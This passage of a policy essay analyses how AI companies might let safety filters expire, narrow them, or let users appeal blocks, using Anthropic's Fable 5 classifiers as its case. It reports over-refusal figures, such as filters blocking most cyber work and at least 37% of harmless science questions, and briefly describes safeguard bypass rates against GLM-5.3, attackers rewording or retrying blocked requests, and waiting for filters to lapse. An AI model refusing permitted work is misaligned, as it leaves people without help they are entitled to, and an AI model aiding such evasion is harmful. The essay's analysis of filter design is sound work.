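A rule that stays too long annoys people every day, and some of them complain, but an attacker who benefits when a needed rule lapses has every reason to keep quiet. A company can partly correct for this by leaving the classifier running after the rule ends, to record what it would have blocked. Unlike the chemical-plant programme, an expired filter can then keep producing evidence.

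Account bans need a different default because there are so many of them. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. If every ban needed renewal, staff could review only a small share, and the rest would lapse, including bans on attackers. Short restrictions for minor breaches can safely expire automatically, but a ban for serious misuse should last until somebody decides to lift it.

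### What Anthropic revised without a deadline

When Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, Anthropic promised in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) to reduce false positives "as quickly as we can" but gave no date. It then loosened its filters twice in three months.

On 7 August, after several weeks of work with comments from experts inside and outside the company, Anthropic announced a rewritten classifier to replace the near-total block on biology. It cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Users could ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result or explain a symptom, and doctors got more help with clinical work.

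The cyber filter became stricter before it became looser. On 30 June, after Amazon's report, Anthropic announced a classifier that blocked a technique but also interrupted more ordinary coding. The technique gave attackers little advantage, since all eight other models in Anthropic's tests, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code that Fable 5 had produced.

On 1 September, Anthropic released a successor model and let it look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. The filter still redirects requests to build exploits (code that uses a vulnerability to break in), run test attacks on a network, or scan programs without their source code. But 63 days after announcing the June patch, Anthropic allowed much of what the patch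 was meant to block. Part of the 60% reduction therefore came from a narrower rule, the kind of change a sunset review is supposed to produce, rather than from a better classifier.

A deadline would probably have made little difference to these revisions. If the biology rule had expired after 30 days, on 9 July, the new classifier would not have been ready, so Anthropic would have had to renew the old rule or leave almost all of biology unfiltered. A 90-day deadline would have fallen on 7 September, after both revisions.

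Commercial pressure seems to have given AI companies much of the push to review their filters that a deadline would. Programmers and people with health questions are a large market. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

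Virologists are a small group, and the vaccine researcher gained much less. On its help page, Anthropic still advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research and calls the filters "intentionally broad". In September the company said its 85% improvement applied to elementary biology and medical questions. It plans to offer professional biologists verified access instead of a narrower rule, and the first participants had enrolled by September.

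An expiry date could most help a group like this, whose complaints carry little commercial weight. If the virology rule had been set to expire six months after launch, renewing it could have required Anthropic to state how many researchers had obtained verified access and why it still needed to block everyone else's questions.

### How sure a company has to be

Suppose a rule reaches its end date and nobody has reviewed it. Let q be the chance that the rule is still needed, L the loss if a needed rule lapses, and C the cost of keeping a rule that nobody needs. The expected loss from lapsing is q × L, and the expected loss from keeping the rule is (1 − q) × C. Lapsing is better only if

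q × L < (1 − q) × C, which is the same as q < C / (L + C).

For a filter against biological weapons, the loss from dropping a rule that is still needed (L) might be 1,000 times the loss from keeping an obsolete one (C). Letting the rule lapse is then better only if the probability that it is still needed (q) is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Even a company that is 99% sure the rule is obsolete should keep it, because if C is one unit, the expected loss is 10 units from letting it lapse and 0.99 units from keeping it.

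For a patch against a minor hacking technique, L might be only five times C, so the patch should lapse only if q is below one in six, or about 17%. If there is a 10% chance that the patch is still needed, the expected loss is 0.5 units from letting it lapse and 0.9 from keeping it, so it should lapse. At 30%, the expected losses are 1.5 and 0.7, so it should stay. Lapsing by default therefore requires some confidence that a rule is unneeded, even when the stakes are modest.

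These ratios are assumptions, and a company would have to estimate its own. A programming benchmark gives some evidence about C for Fable 5.1. The same underlying model scored 60.9% with the lighter filters of Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% with Fable 5.1's filters, when Opus models finished the blocked tasks. A loss of five percentage points is noticeable but not severe, though the average doesn't show how much the worst-affected users lose.

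The best argument for letting rules lapse by default is that if staff reliably renew the rules they need, a rule that nobody renews is probably useless. Suppose a company has 1,000 rules and still needs half of them. Staff renew 95% of the needed rules and, out of habit, 20% of the others. Then 25 needed rules and 400 unneeded ones lapse, so q, the share of lapsed rules that were still needed, is 25 in 425, or about 6%.

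This is low enough for the hacking patch but about 60 times too high for the biology rule. To get q below 0.1%, staff would have to overlook fewer than one needed rule in 1,250. Even a rule with nearly unanimous support can lapse, as the chemical-plant programme did.

Both losses also grow until someone corrects the mistake. Suppose a lapsed patch does five times as much damage per week as a stale one, but the company takes ten weeks to notice the lapse and only two to act on users' complaints. L is then 25 times C, and q must be below about 4%, so the 6% from the example is too high. A company that lets rules lapse should therefore watch closely for misuse, because slow detection can make lapsing by default the worse choice.

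The company's losses from letting a filter lapse may differ from the public's. If the June patch had expired, the public would probably have lost little, since weaker models could do the same things. But Anthropic might have lost its newest model again, because the government had reserved the right to bring back the export controls. To avoid that risk, the company would renew the patch every time, even if it was useless to everyone else. An expiry date on a filter that a government has demanded works only if the government accepts the date too.

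### Expiry when something happens

An end date is a guess about when a rule will stop being useful. A company could instead name an event that would remove the reason for the rule, or at least justify reviewing it.

One possible trigger for a review is the arrival of a new model. Anthropic already matches its filters to what each model can do. It applies no biology fallback to Opus 5, but it gave the more capable Opus 5.5 a biology classifier similar to Fable 5's. A new model should start a review without ending the old rules, because a stronger model usually makes them more necessary. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested the underlying model's ability to help with biological weapons. It found more ability than in the previous model but less than its next risk tier requires, and it kept the limits on research biology, in effect renewing them with a stated reason.

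Filters also change between model releases. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a "material-model-change trigger" for AI systems that government agencies use. An agency would have to go through a new procedure whenever an update to its system amounted to amending the rule the system applies. By that standard, the June cyber classifier needed its own review, since it changed what programmers could ask even though Fable 5 stayed the same. A change of fallback model could count as well, because users lost less by being blocked once blocked biology questions went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

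The more contested event is the release of a freely downloadable model that can give the help the filter withholds. A filter on Claude does little good if attackers can get the same help from a model with no working filter, but it still keeps answers from honest users. Uren (2026) makes a strong version of this argument about hacking in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, holding that freely available models have closed the gap.

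Downloadable models still trail the most advanced models at hacking, but the gap is short. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. On individual hacking tasks, the downloadable model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In longer simulated attacks on a company network, it matched a model nearly seven months older about as closely. For most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6.

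Its successor, GLM-5.3, came out in August. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026) places its cyber ability level with that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. A model at that level can still do damage. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped to users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

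An event-based rule would have to specify which test counts, because the measures disagree. Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading models, or about level with those of January or February 2026. That was before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its first model to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish. Yet Anthropic's own study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), likens GLM-5.3's ability to build such attacks to Mythos Preview's. A trigger based on Epoch AI's index might therefore fire months later than one based on Anthropic's tests. The study also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

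Expiry should depend on the specific task that the filter blocks. In figures reported by Axios in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed it at turning them into attacks. About two weeks later, Anthropic allowed the first task on Fable 5.1 and kept the second blocked. Its announcement doesn't mention GLM-5.3, but an event-based rule would have produced the same result.

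Anthropic has already proposed a measure that could be used here. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a way to score the severity of filter breaches. One criterion is how much a breach lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already allow. If a breach scores low because anyone can download a tool that does the same thing, the rule it bypassed protects very little.

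For the same reason, a downloadable model has to be compared with the model behind the filter, not with the fallback. The fallback already gives a blocked user access to Opus 5. A downloadable model that equals Opus 5 makes the fallback less valuable, but the filter still withholds whatever Fable 5 can do that Opus 5 can't.

The downloadable-model argument is much weaker for biology, partly because the evidence is thin. AISI warns that its hacking results are not evidence about other abilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks too, and that the model refused none of the dual-use ones. This is worrying, but the filter is on Fable 5, not Opus 4.7. Anthropic says even the newer Opus 5 falls short of Fable 5 on long projects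 that could lead to new and dangerous discoveries.

The ratio also determines how sure a company must be before it drops a rule. At 5 to 1, it can do so once it is about 83% sure that a downloadable model would help attackers just as much. At 1,000 to 1, it has to be 99.9% sure, and no benchmark is that reliable. Keeping a hacking filter also does more harm once attackers have capable models of their own, because defenders then need equally good help to find and fix the flaws first. Defenders can patch software in a few days, but they have no comparable way to protect people against a new virus.

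Filters on frontier AI development fall somewhere between the two. A downloadable model equally good at AI research would undercut Anthropic's aim of not speeding up less careful developers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put downloadable models' lag in general ability at four months in May 2026, though general ability may be a poor guide to skill at designing chips or training systems.

One advantage of this trigger is that it can't be undone. Once people have copies of a model, its developer can't recall them or restore safeguards that users remove. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, gave it only to vetted security partners for two weeks and then released it to everyone, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That restriction ended on schedule, and Z.ai can't reimpose it. Anthropic could switch an expired filter back on within hours, but it couldn't take back answers the model had given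 in the meantime.

### Attackers who wait and staff who always renew

If Anthropic announced that its biology rule would end on 1 March, a group that wanted help with a virus could prepare its questions and send them that morning. The group would gain nothing by waiting if the rule were renewed, and a company can publish the date of a review without promising the result.

Keeping expiry dates secret protects emergency patches less well, because someone who knows the blocked technique can retry it every week with a short program and will soon find out when it works again. A patch should therefore lapse only if the company would accept the technique becoming usable the same day.

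The opposite danger is that renewal is too easy. American licensing boards nearly always survived their sunset reviews. Unlike the legislators, an AI company also has reason to fear blame for a single missed attack. Its staff could renew every rule in a few minutes by copying last year's reasons, and blocked users would see no change.

Requiring evidence would make careless renewal harder. Staff could silently run a narrower classifier on the same traffic and count how many harmless requests it would release and how many dangerous ones it would miss. This is more informative than a random sample of blocked requests, most of which will be harmless even if the filter is good. Someone other than the rule's author should then decide whether to renew it, and a second renewal could need the agreement of an outside reviewer with access to the secret details. If staff still renew carelessly, they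 will at least leave a dated record of figures that the reviewer can check.

### Narrow by default

Most of these problems shrink if a missed deadline narrows a rule instead of ending it. For example, the hypothetical filter from earlier blocks 98 of 100 dangerous requests and 60,000 harmless ones with a wide margin, but 80 dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless ones with a narrow margin.

Narrowing the margin releases 59,000 harmless requests and lets 18 more dangerous ones through, or about 3,300 harmless requests for each dangerous one. Ending the rule would then release only 1,000 more harmless requests and let through another 80 dangerous ones, or 12.5 for each. If one dangerous answer does as much harm as 1,000 needless blocks, narrowing the margin is worthwhile, but ending the rule would do far more harm than good. If it does as much harm as 10,000, the company should keep both the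 rule and its wide margin.

An attacker who waited for the deadline would also gain less, because most of the material that becomes available is harmless. If staff forgot the date, the most dangerous material would stay blocked while they caught up.

A company can't narrow a filter on schedule unless it has a narrower version ready. Anthropic had no precise biology classifier in June 2026. It could have raised the threshold on the crude one, but that might have let through dangerous requests along with harmless ones. The first deadline for a new filter should therefore be the date by which the company must build and test a narrower version. Judging by Fable 5, about two months seems realistic. If nothing is ready by then, the wide filter should stay in place and the company should say publicly that it has missed the date.

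How much the vaccine researcher gains depends on how the company writes the narrower rule. A rule aimed at methods for growing viruses could let Fable 5 answer her question about infant immunity while still blocking the protocol she attached. A rule covering all of virology would block both, however often it came up for renewal.

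## What counts as an appeal, and what exists now

An expiry date does little for someone blocked by mistake under a sound rule. If the guard misclassified the vaccine researcher's weakened strain as dangerous, she needs someone to review her request again soon. Anthropic and OpenAI give users several ways to respond to a restriction, but hardly any get a single blocked question reconsidered.

### The parts of an appeal

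In the late 1960s, New York City stopped a family's welfare payments once a caseworker and a supervisor agreed that the family no longer qualified. The city sent a letter with reasons and gave the family seven days to ask a higher official for a review, but only in writing. The family could get an in-person hearing only after the payments had stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held 5–3 that this was not enough for people who lived on the payments.

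The hearing the Court required has five parts, and Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to provide a less demanding version of each.

| Part | *Goldberg v. Kelly* | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Timely, with detailed reasons | A statement of reasons (Article 17) |
| A chance to answer | In person, with evidence and questions to witnesses | A free electronic complaint, for at least six months |
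| A decision-maker not bound by the first decision | Someone who took no part in it | Qualified staff must supervise; automation can't decide alone |
| Power to reverse | The payments continue | The platform must reverse if the complaint gives sufficient grounds |
| A reply | A decision with reasons and the evidence behind it | A reasoned decision without undue delay |

An appeal doesn't need a court, since platforms already apply Article 20 to millions of decisions. Article 20 does not clearly cover a chatbot's refusals, but *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) gives a similar definition of an appeal for AI systems. It describes a "credible second look" that people can easily request, with an impartial reviewer and an effective remedy.

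A filter can't follow *Goldberg*, which required welfare payments to continue until the hearing, because an attacker would already have Fable 5's answer by the time staff reviewed the block. The researcher therefore has to wait for the review, with Opus 5's answer in the meantime. A firm that does all its work on Claude and loses its account is closer to the welfare recipient, since a mistaken ban stops its work at once.

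The decision-maker's independence needs more thought when a machine made the first decision. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from a professional association for people who moderate online content, explains that companies usually handle appeals with the same tools and systems as the first review. They do this because if the two reviews often disagree, staff may repeatedly restore and revoke the same penalty. A second human moderator can still see what the first one missed, but a classifier will give the same request practically the same score, so running it again is not a review. If a policy-reading model decided the appeal instead, Article 20 would also require qualified staff to supervise it.

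### Contesting a block or changing the request

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting an algorithm's refusal from seeking "recourse". A person who contests a decision presumes it may be wrong and looks for evidence to overturn it. A person who seeks recourse accepts the decision and changes something to pass next time, as a loan applicant might pay off an old debt.

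If the researcher deletes her attachment and asks again, that counts as recourse, because her request no longer contains a protocol for growing a virus. Rewording is harder to classify. Rephrasing the same harmless question changes only the decision, whereas the applicant who pays off a debt also becomes more likely to repay the new loan. The researcher does nothing wrong by rephrasing, but attackers rephrase dangerous requests in the same way. If her rewording works, the mistake also remains uncorrected for the next person who asks.

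To say when a decision is open to contest, Freiesleben and colleagues compare it with the decision-maker's own standards. Applied to a filter, let p be the real share of requests with certain features that are dangerous, let p̂ be the filter's estimate of that share, and let τ be the threshold the company has chosen. The filter blocks a request if p̂ > τ. That decision can be wrong in two senses:

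- It is "epistemically" incorrect if an accurate estimate would have given the opposite result, for example if p̂ > τ but p is below τ.
- It is "normatively" incorrect if it gets the individual case wrong, for example if the filter blocks a request that is in fact harmless.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company blocks any biology request with more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. Requests containing a protocol for growing a human virus are dangerous 0.5% of the time, and those containing a protocol for a weakened vaccine strain are dangerous 0.05% of the time. If the guard misclassified the researcher's file as a human virus protocol, the block misapplied the threshold and also stopped a harmless request, and she can contest it by pointing out what the file says. If her file did contain a human virus protocol, the company applied its threshold correctly but still blocked a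 harmless request, as it does in most of the cases that make up the safety margin.

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision-maker to reverse a decision. One is evidence that the system had wrong information about the person, like the misread file. Another is decisive information that the system never considered, such as a biosafety committee's approval of the researcher's project. Most honest users blocked within the safety margin would need this second kind, which helps only if the company can check it.

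The remaining kind is "predictive multiplicity", where other equally well-supported models reach a different result. If Anthropic trained a second, equally accurate classifier and it allowed the vaccine question, the block would have depended on an arbitrary choice in training. That is a good argument in lending, but a weaker one for dangerous biology, where a company might reasonably block a request if either classifier flagged it.

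None of this evidence would help if the rule covered all virology on purpose. The researcher would then have to argue that the rule is too broad, and Freiesleben and colleagues set aside such disputes about a decision-maker's own norms. US administrative law handles them through a separate procedure, in which anyone with an interest in a federal rule may petition the agency to amend or repeal it, and an agency that refuses must usually give brief reasons. An AI company could also accept petitions against its filter rules, and one well-argued petition from a society of virologists might help more people than many individual appeals.

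### What a blocked user can do now

A blocked user can retry, switch models or send feedback, but Anthropic does not promise to reply to the feedback or reconsider the request. It also invites emails about safety mechanisms that cause problems and asks for enough detail for staff to reproduce the issue.

Banned users have much more recourse. They can log in and fill out an appeal form, and Anthropic's Safeguards team can then investigate further and restore the account. Anthropic says it will reply, but it warned that replies were taking longer than normal after a recent launch. If Anthropic has paused a whole organisation, its members can press a button to request a review, and people who think a warning was mistaken can send an email. The weak point is independence, because the Safeguards team also runs the system that detects violations and enforces the rules.

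Notice can be poor too. In April 2026, a company with more than 60 Claude accounts lost access to all of them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that the company complained publicly that it had received no explanation and could appeal only through a Google form. Anthropic restored the accounts, and the only apparent explanation was a false positive. The company won its appeal, but had to make its case without knowing what it was accused of.

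Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) may explain why users can appeal bans but not blocks. It lists warnings, limits and suspensions as responses to a suspected violation, and describes real-time blocks separately. If a block doesn't imply that the user did anything wrong, a company may feel there is nothing to appeal. But the researcher objects to not getting an answer, whether or not anyone suspects her of a violation.

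OpenAI's arrangements are similar. *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* says users who receive a warning can appeal through a link in the email or an online form. OpenAI asks for account details and relevant context, and promises to review the appeal and respond. Replies may vary in how much they explain. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter describes losing an account for "Cyber Abuse" after pasting in the CVs of professional security testers. The recruiter appealed and got a stock message that upheld the ban and closed the case. This is one person's unconfirmed report, but it illustrates how a user can complete a formal appeal process and still not know whether anybody read the appeal.

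### Verified access

Both companies also offer verified access, which a user must arrange before asking the question. For hacking, Anthropic treats this as the main way to get past its filters. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on Anthropic's general models "block most cyber work", and says the company blocks less for security professionals who pass its checks.

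The programme has had three tiers since October 2026, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks and building exploits | Two weeks |
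| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None; reviewed with the US government |

Applicants must prove who they are, in some cases with a passport and a live selfie. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access must also provide evidence of its organisation's security programme and of its own work. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the scheme to the "know your customer" checks that banks run before opening an account.

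For a professional who asks such questions every day, verification is better than an appeal because one decision covers thousands of requests, and the company can check evidence that it could never verify in a complaint about a single block. An impostor who can write like a virologist may still be unable to produce an accreditation. But verification only determines who may ask, so it leaves open whether the filter was right to block a particular request. It also excludes people for reasons unrelated to what they asked. For example, Anthropic may turn down an organisation because of the legal environment it works in or because it mainly serves military or police customers.

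A refused applicant can apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, but this is a new application, not a review of the refusal. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Its guide describes no way to appeal either decision, whereas US agencies must give more warning before taking away a licence than at any other step.

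This programme offers the closest thing to an appeal against a block. In September 2026, a newly approved member posted the approval email online. The email, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), says approved users may still be blocked when doing legitimate work. It tells them to check first that they are using the right account and that the activity isn't one that stays prohibited for everyone, such as developing ransomware. If both checks pass, they can fill in a "false positive escalation form", and staff "will review the specific block".

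This includes a chance to respond and review by a human who did not make the first decision. The email promises neither a reply nor the release of the blocked answer, so it falls short of a full appeal. People without verified access are directed to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form, where users with cyber blocks can apply for a "safeguards adjustment" that would change what their account may ask from then on.

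| Channel | What it decides | Can it reverse the restriction? | Is there a reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback report (Anthropic) | How to improve the filter | No | None promised |
| Escalation form for verified cyber users (Anthropic) | Whether one block was a mistake | Not promised | Not promised |
| Cyber verification (Anthropic) | What an account may ask in future | Only for later requests | Yes |
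| Ban appeal (Anthropic) | Whether to restore an account | Yes | Yes |
| Warning appeal (OpenAI) | Whether a warning was an error | Implied | Yes |

OpenAI's trusted-access schemes belong in the same category as Anthropic's cyber verification. One covers life-science research, and another, Trusted Access for Cyber, covers security work. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu, who enrolled in the cyber scheme, calls it similar to Anthropic's.

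The vaccine researcher cannot appeal under any of these arrangements. Even the cyber programme leaves Anthropic's biology filters in place, and only her university could apply to the life-sciences programme.

### How often banned users win

Figures exist only for bans. The table compares the totals Anthropic published for the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
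|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Reversals per 100 appeals | 3.3 | 10.6 |

Bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold, so banned users were about as likely to appeal as before, but reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. One faulty detector could also have banned thousands of people whose accounts staff later restored together. The totals don't show which of these happened, and they cover every kind of violation, not only dangerous requests.

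Social media platforms in the EU reverse their decisions far more often. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in the Act's first two years, and that platforms overturned around 30% of them. These decisions include removed posts and reduced visibility as well as suspended accounts, so the gap between 30% and Anthropic's 10.6% is weak evidence of who makes more mistakes.

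### Outside review in Europe

EU users who lose an appeal, or don't want to rely on the platform's own staff, can go to an independent dispute body certified under Article 21 of the Act. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. Its *Transparency Report* counts more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, of which the Centre could accept about 12,400.

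The Centre made 10,285 decisions. Its staff saw the disputed content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. In the other 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the content by the deadline, usually 30 days, so the Centre decided for the user by default.

Disputes over suspended accounts were the worst category. The Centre asks platforms for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules, but they sometimes replied that they could not find it, or sent only the user's profile bio. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, faced more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspensions and supplied the content in fewer than 100. Across all platforms, the Centre could examine fewer than 150 suspensions, and it sided with the user in about a third of them.

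A default win is often worth little because the decisions are not binding. Platforms must engage with them in good faith, but many don't report whether they complied. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives figures from User Rights, a German dispute body where Eder and Russo work. Cases ended in line with that body's view almost 90% of the time at TikTok and around 13% at Meta. An outside ruling can therefore get good results when a platform cooperates, but it achieves little otherwise.

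An outside reviewer of AI filters would run into the same problem sooner. Anthropic keeps traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days, while Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a case. The record could be gone before anyone looked at it, unless the company saved the blocked request, everything the model had read and the guard's scores as soon as an appeal arrived. The researcher could resend her question and protocol, but she couldn't reconstruct a web page the model had read in the background.

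### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

A reversal rate covers only the decisions that people appeal, which may be very different from the rest. Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 requests, and 1,000 of those blocks (10%) are mistakes. Users appeal 100 of the mistaken blocks. If they also appeal 90 of the correct ones, a perfect reviewer reverses 100 of 190 decisions, or 53%. If attackers instead use automation to appeal 1,900 correct blocks, the reviewer reverses 100 of 2,000, or 5%, even though the filter's error rate is still 10%.

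*AppealMod* (2023) reports this effect in an experiment with real Reddit users. The system asked banned users for more information before a human moderator saw their appeal, and many gave up at that point. Moderators saw only about 30% of the appeals but granted roughly as many as in a comparison group without the extra step. The share they granted of the appeals they saw therefore roughly tripled, although the process for banning users had not changed.

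The share of appeals that users win also depends on which decisions the reviewer counts. Users won 59% of Appeals Centre Europe's cases when default decisions are excluded, and 88% when they are included. Most of those default decisions were made because platforms failed to send the content. A reviewer can also be wrong, or restore someone's access as a goodwill gesture.

An AI filter could have a low reversal rate on appeal and still block a great deal of harmless work. If a rule bars all virology questions, a reviewer who applies it will uphold the block on the vaccine question every time. The company can then report that its filter almost never errs. That would be accurate by the company's definition of a false positive, but a virologist couldn't use the figure to judge how often the filter blocks harmless questions.

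If Anthropic was right to reverse all 42,000 bans, it made at least that many mistakes, about 0.4% of the bans in that half-year. The real number could be much higher, since 96% or 97% of banned users did not appeal. Some were surely attackers who opened another account, and some may have been honest people who gave up. To find the error rate, Anthropic would have to re-examine a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed.

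### Whether appeals make people feel fairly treated

TSPA says the main purposes of appeals include correcting mistakes, finding out how well users understand the rules, and showing people that someone has listened. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested several forms of appeal against automated moderation in a large online experiment. None of them made people see the decisions as more fair, accountable or trustworthy, or feel more in control, than offering no appeal at all.

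The result suggests that adding an appeal form is a poor way to improve a filter's image. Appeals may still be worth having to correct mistakes, because a researcher who gets her answer benefits even if she still thinks the system is unfair. The result may also not carry over to AI filters, because it concerns social media, where people lose their own words or photographs. Someone who is refused an answer might care less about being heard and more about getting the answer quickly.

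Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues asked users to design their own appeals in a follow-up study, *Contestability For Content Moderation* (2021). The users wanted better communication, more compassion and people like themselves represented in the process. In a case from the study's introduction, Facebook suspended the account of Lance Brown Eyes when it required users to go by their real names. A reviewer familiar with Native American names would probably have spotted the mistake at once, which suggests why representation matters. A biologist reviewing blocked questions about vaccine strains would likewise be better able to spot mistakes.

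Automated appeals seem to do badly on all these counts. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* (Are) studied users whom Instagram and TikTok had removed, including activists, sex educators and sex workers, and found worrying gaps in the platforms' automated appeals. The study drew on the views of people who had lost content or accounts, so it can't show how common such failures are.

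In Vaccaro and colleagues' first study, many people who appealed disputed the decision itself, but others objected to the purpose of moderation, the use of automation or the inconsistency of the whole system. An AI company should expect the same mix of complaints. The researcher may write that her strain is weakened, which a reviewer can act on, and add that no sensible rule would cover infant immunity. If the reviewer can only uphold or lift a single block, the second complaint won't reach the staff who write the rule unless someone passes it on.

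## How many errors appeals can correct

An appeal corrects one block, and only if the person blocked takes the trouble to appeal. If the vaccine researcher could appeal and won, she would get her answer, but the filter would still block the next virologist who asked the same question. Whether a company should pay to review her appeal depends on how much the block harms her, how likely a reviewer is to find a mistake, and how much the review costs. US courts weigh similar factors when they decide how much procedure a government agency must provide.

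### The test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

In 1972, a disabled worker named Eldridge filled in a questionnaire about his health. A state agency read it alongside reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant and concluded that he was no longer disabled, so his benefits stopped. Eldridge argued that he should have had a hearing in person first, as welfare recipients did after *Goldberg v. Kelly*. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to two and set out a test that courts still apply. It has three factors:

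1. The private interest that the decision affects
2. The risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and the probable value of extra safeguards
3. The government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

The Court thought Eldridge had less at stake than a welfare recipient, because disability benefits don't depend on need and he would get back payments if he won. It expected a live hearing to improve accuracy only a little, since these cases are decided mostly on written medical reports. It also warned that money spent protecting people who probably don't qualify "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving".

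The test doesn't bind Anthropic, but it is a sensible way to assess a blocked question. The researcher usually has little at stake, because Opus 5's answer comes straight away and Fable 5's would come about a day later, whereas Eldridge faced a wait of more than a year.

How much a review helps depends on what went wrong. A trained reviewer can tell within minutes whether her protocol describes a weakened strain, but nobody can tell from what she types whether she is telling the truth about being a vaccine researcher.

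About three-quarters of the reversals in disability cases came from a fresh look at the written file, which typically took two months, and the rest came from later stages. The first stage catches the easiest mistakes, which is a good reason for a company to start with a quick review on paper.

Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that after the benefits stopped, the Eldridges lost their home to foreclosure and slept in one bed. The majority said procedure should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". A company that follows the majority should still apply the test separately to each kind of restriction, because an average over all blocked users would hide the harm to a firm that loses its only account.

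### Fifty thousand blocks a day

Assessing the second factor requires an error rate. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluation as Due Process* that an agency can't do this weighing if it hasn't measured its errors. AI companies publish few such measurements, so the following example is illustrative.

A company receives 10 million requests a day on sensitive subjects, and 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. Its filter catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It therefore blocks 950 of the 1,000 dangerous requests and about 50,000 of the 9,999,000 harmless ones. About 98% of its roughly 50,900 blocks are errors.

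If 3.5% of blocked users appeal, roughly the rate among banned Claude users, the company gets 1,780 appeals a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 300 hours, which is a day's work for 50 reviewers who each spend six hours on cases. A company of this size could afford that. But even if the reviewers never made a mistake, they would correct only 1,750 of the 50,000 errors. If appealing took one click, half of all blocked users might do it, but reviewing their appeals would take more than 4,200 hours a day and still leave half the errors uncorrected.

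The result moves a great deal with the false-positive rate:

| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | Blocks a day | Share that are errors | Appeals a day | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5,950 | 84% | 210 | 35 |
| 0.38% | 38,900 | 98% | 1,360 | 230 |
| 0.5% | 50,900 | 98% | 1,780 | 300 |
| 37% | 3.7 million | Over 99.9% | 130,000 | 21,600 |

The guard built by Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of real traffic, and Anthropic's first guard flagged 0.38%. Both rates are probably too low for this example, because most of that traffic had nothing to do with weapons. The highest rate comes from the test results in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Fable 5's score on graduate-level science questions fell by almost 38 points once refusals counted as failures, so its launch filters must have blocked at least 37% of those harmless questions.

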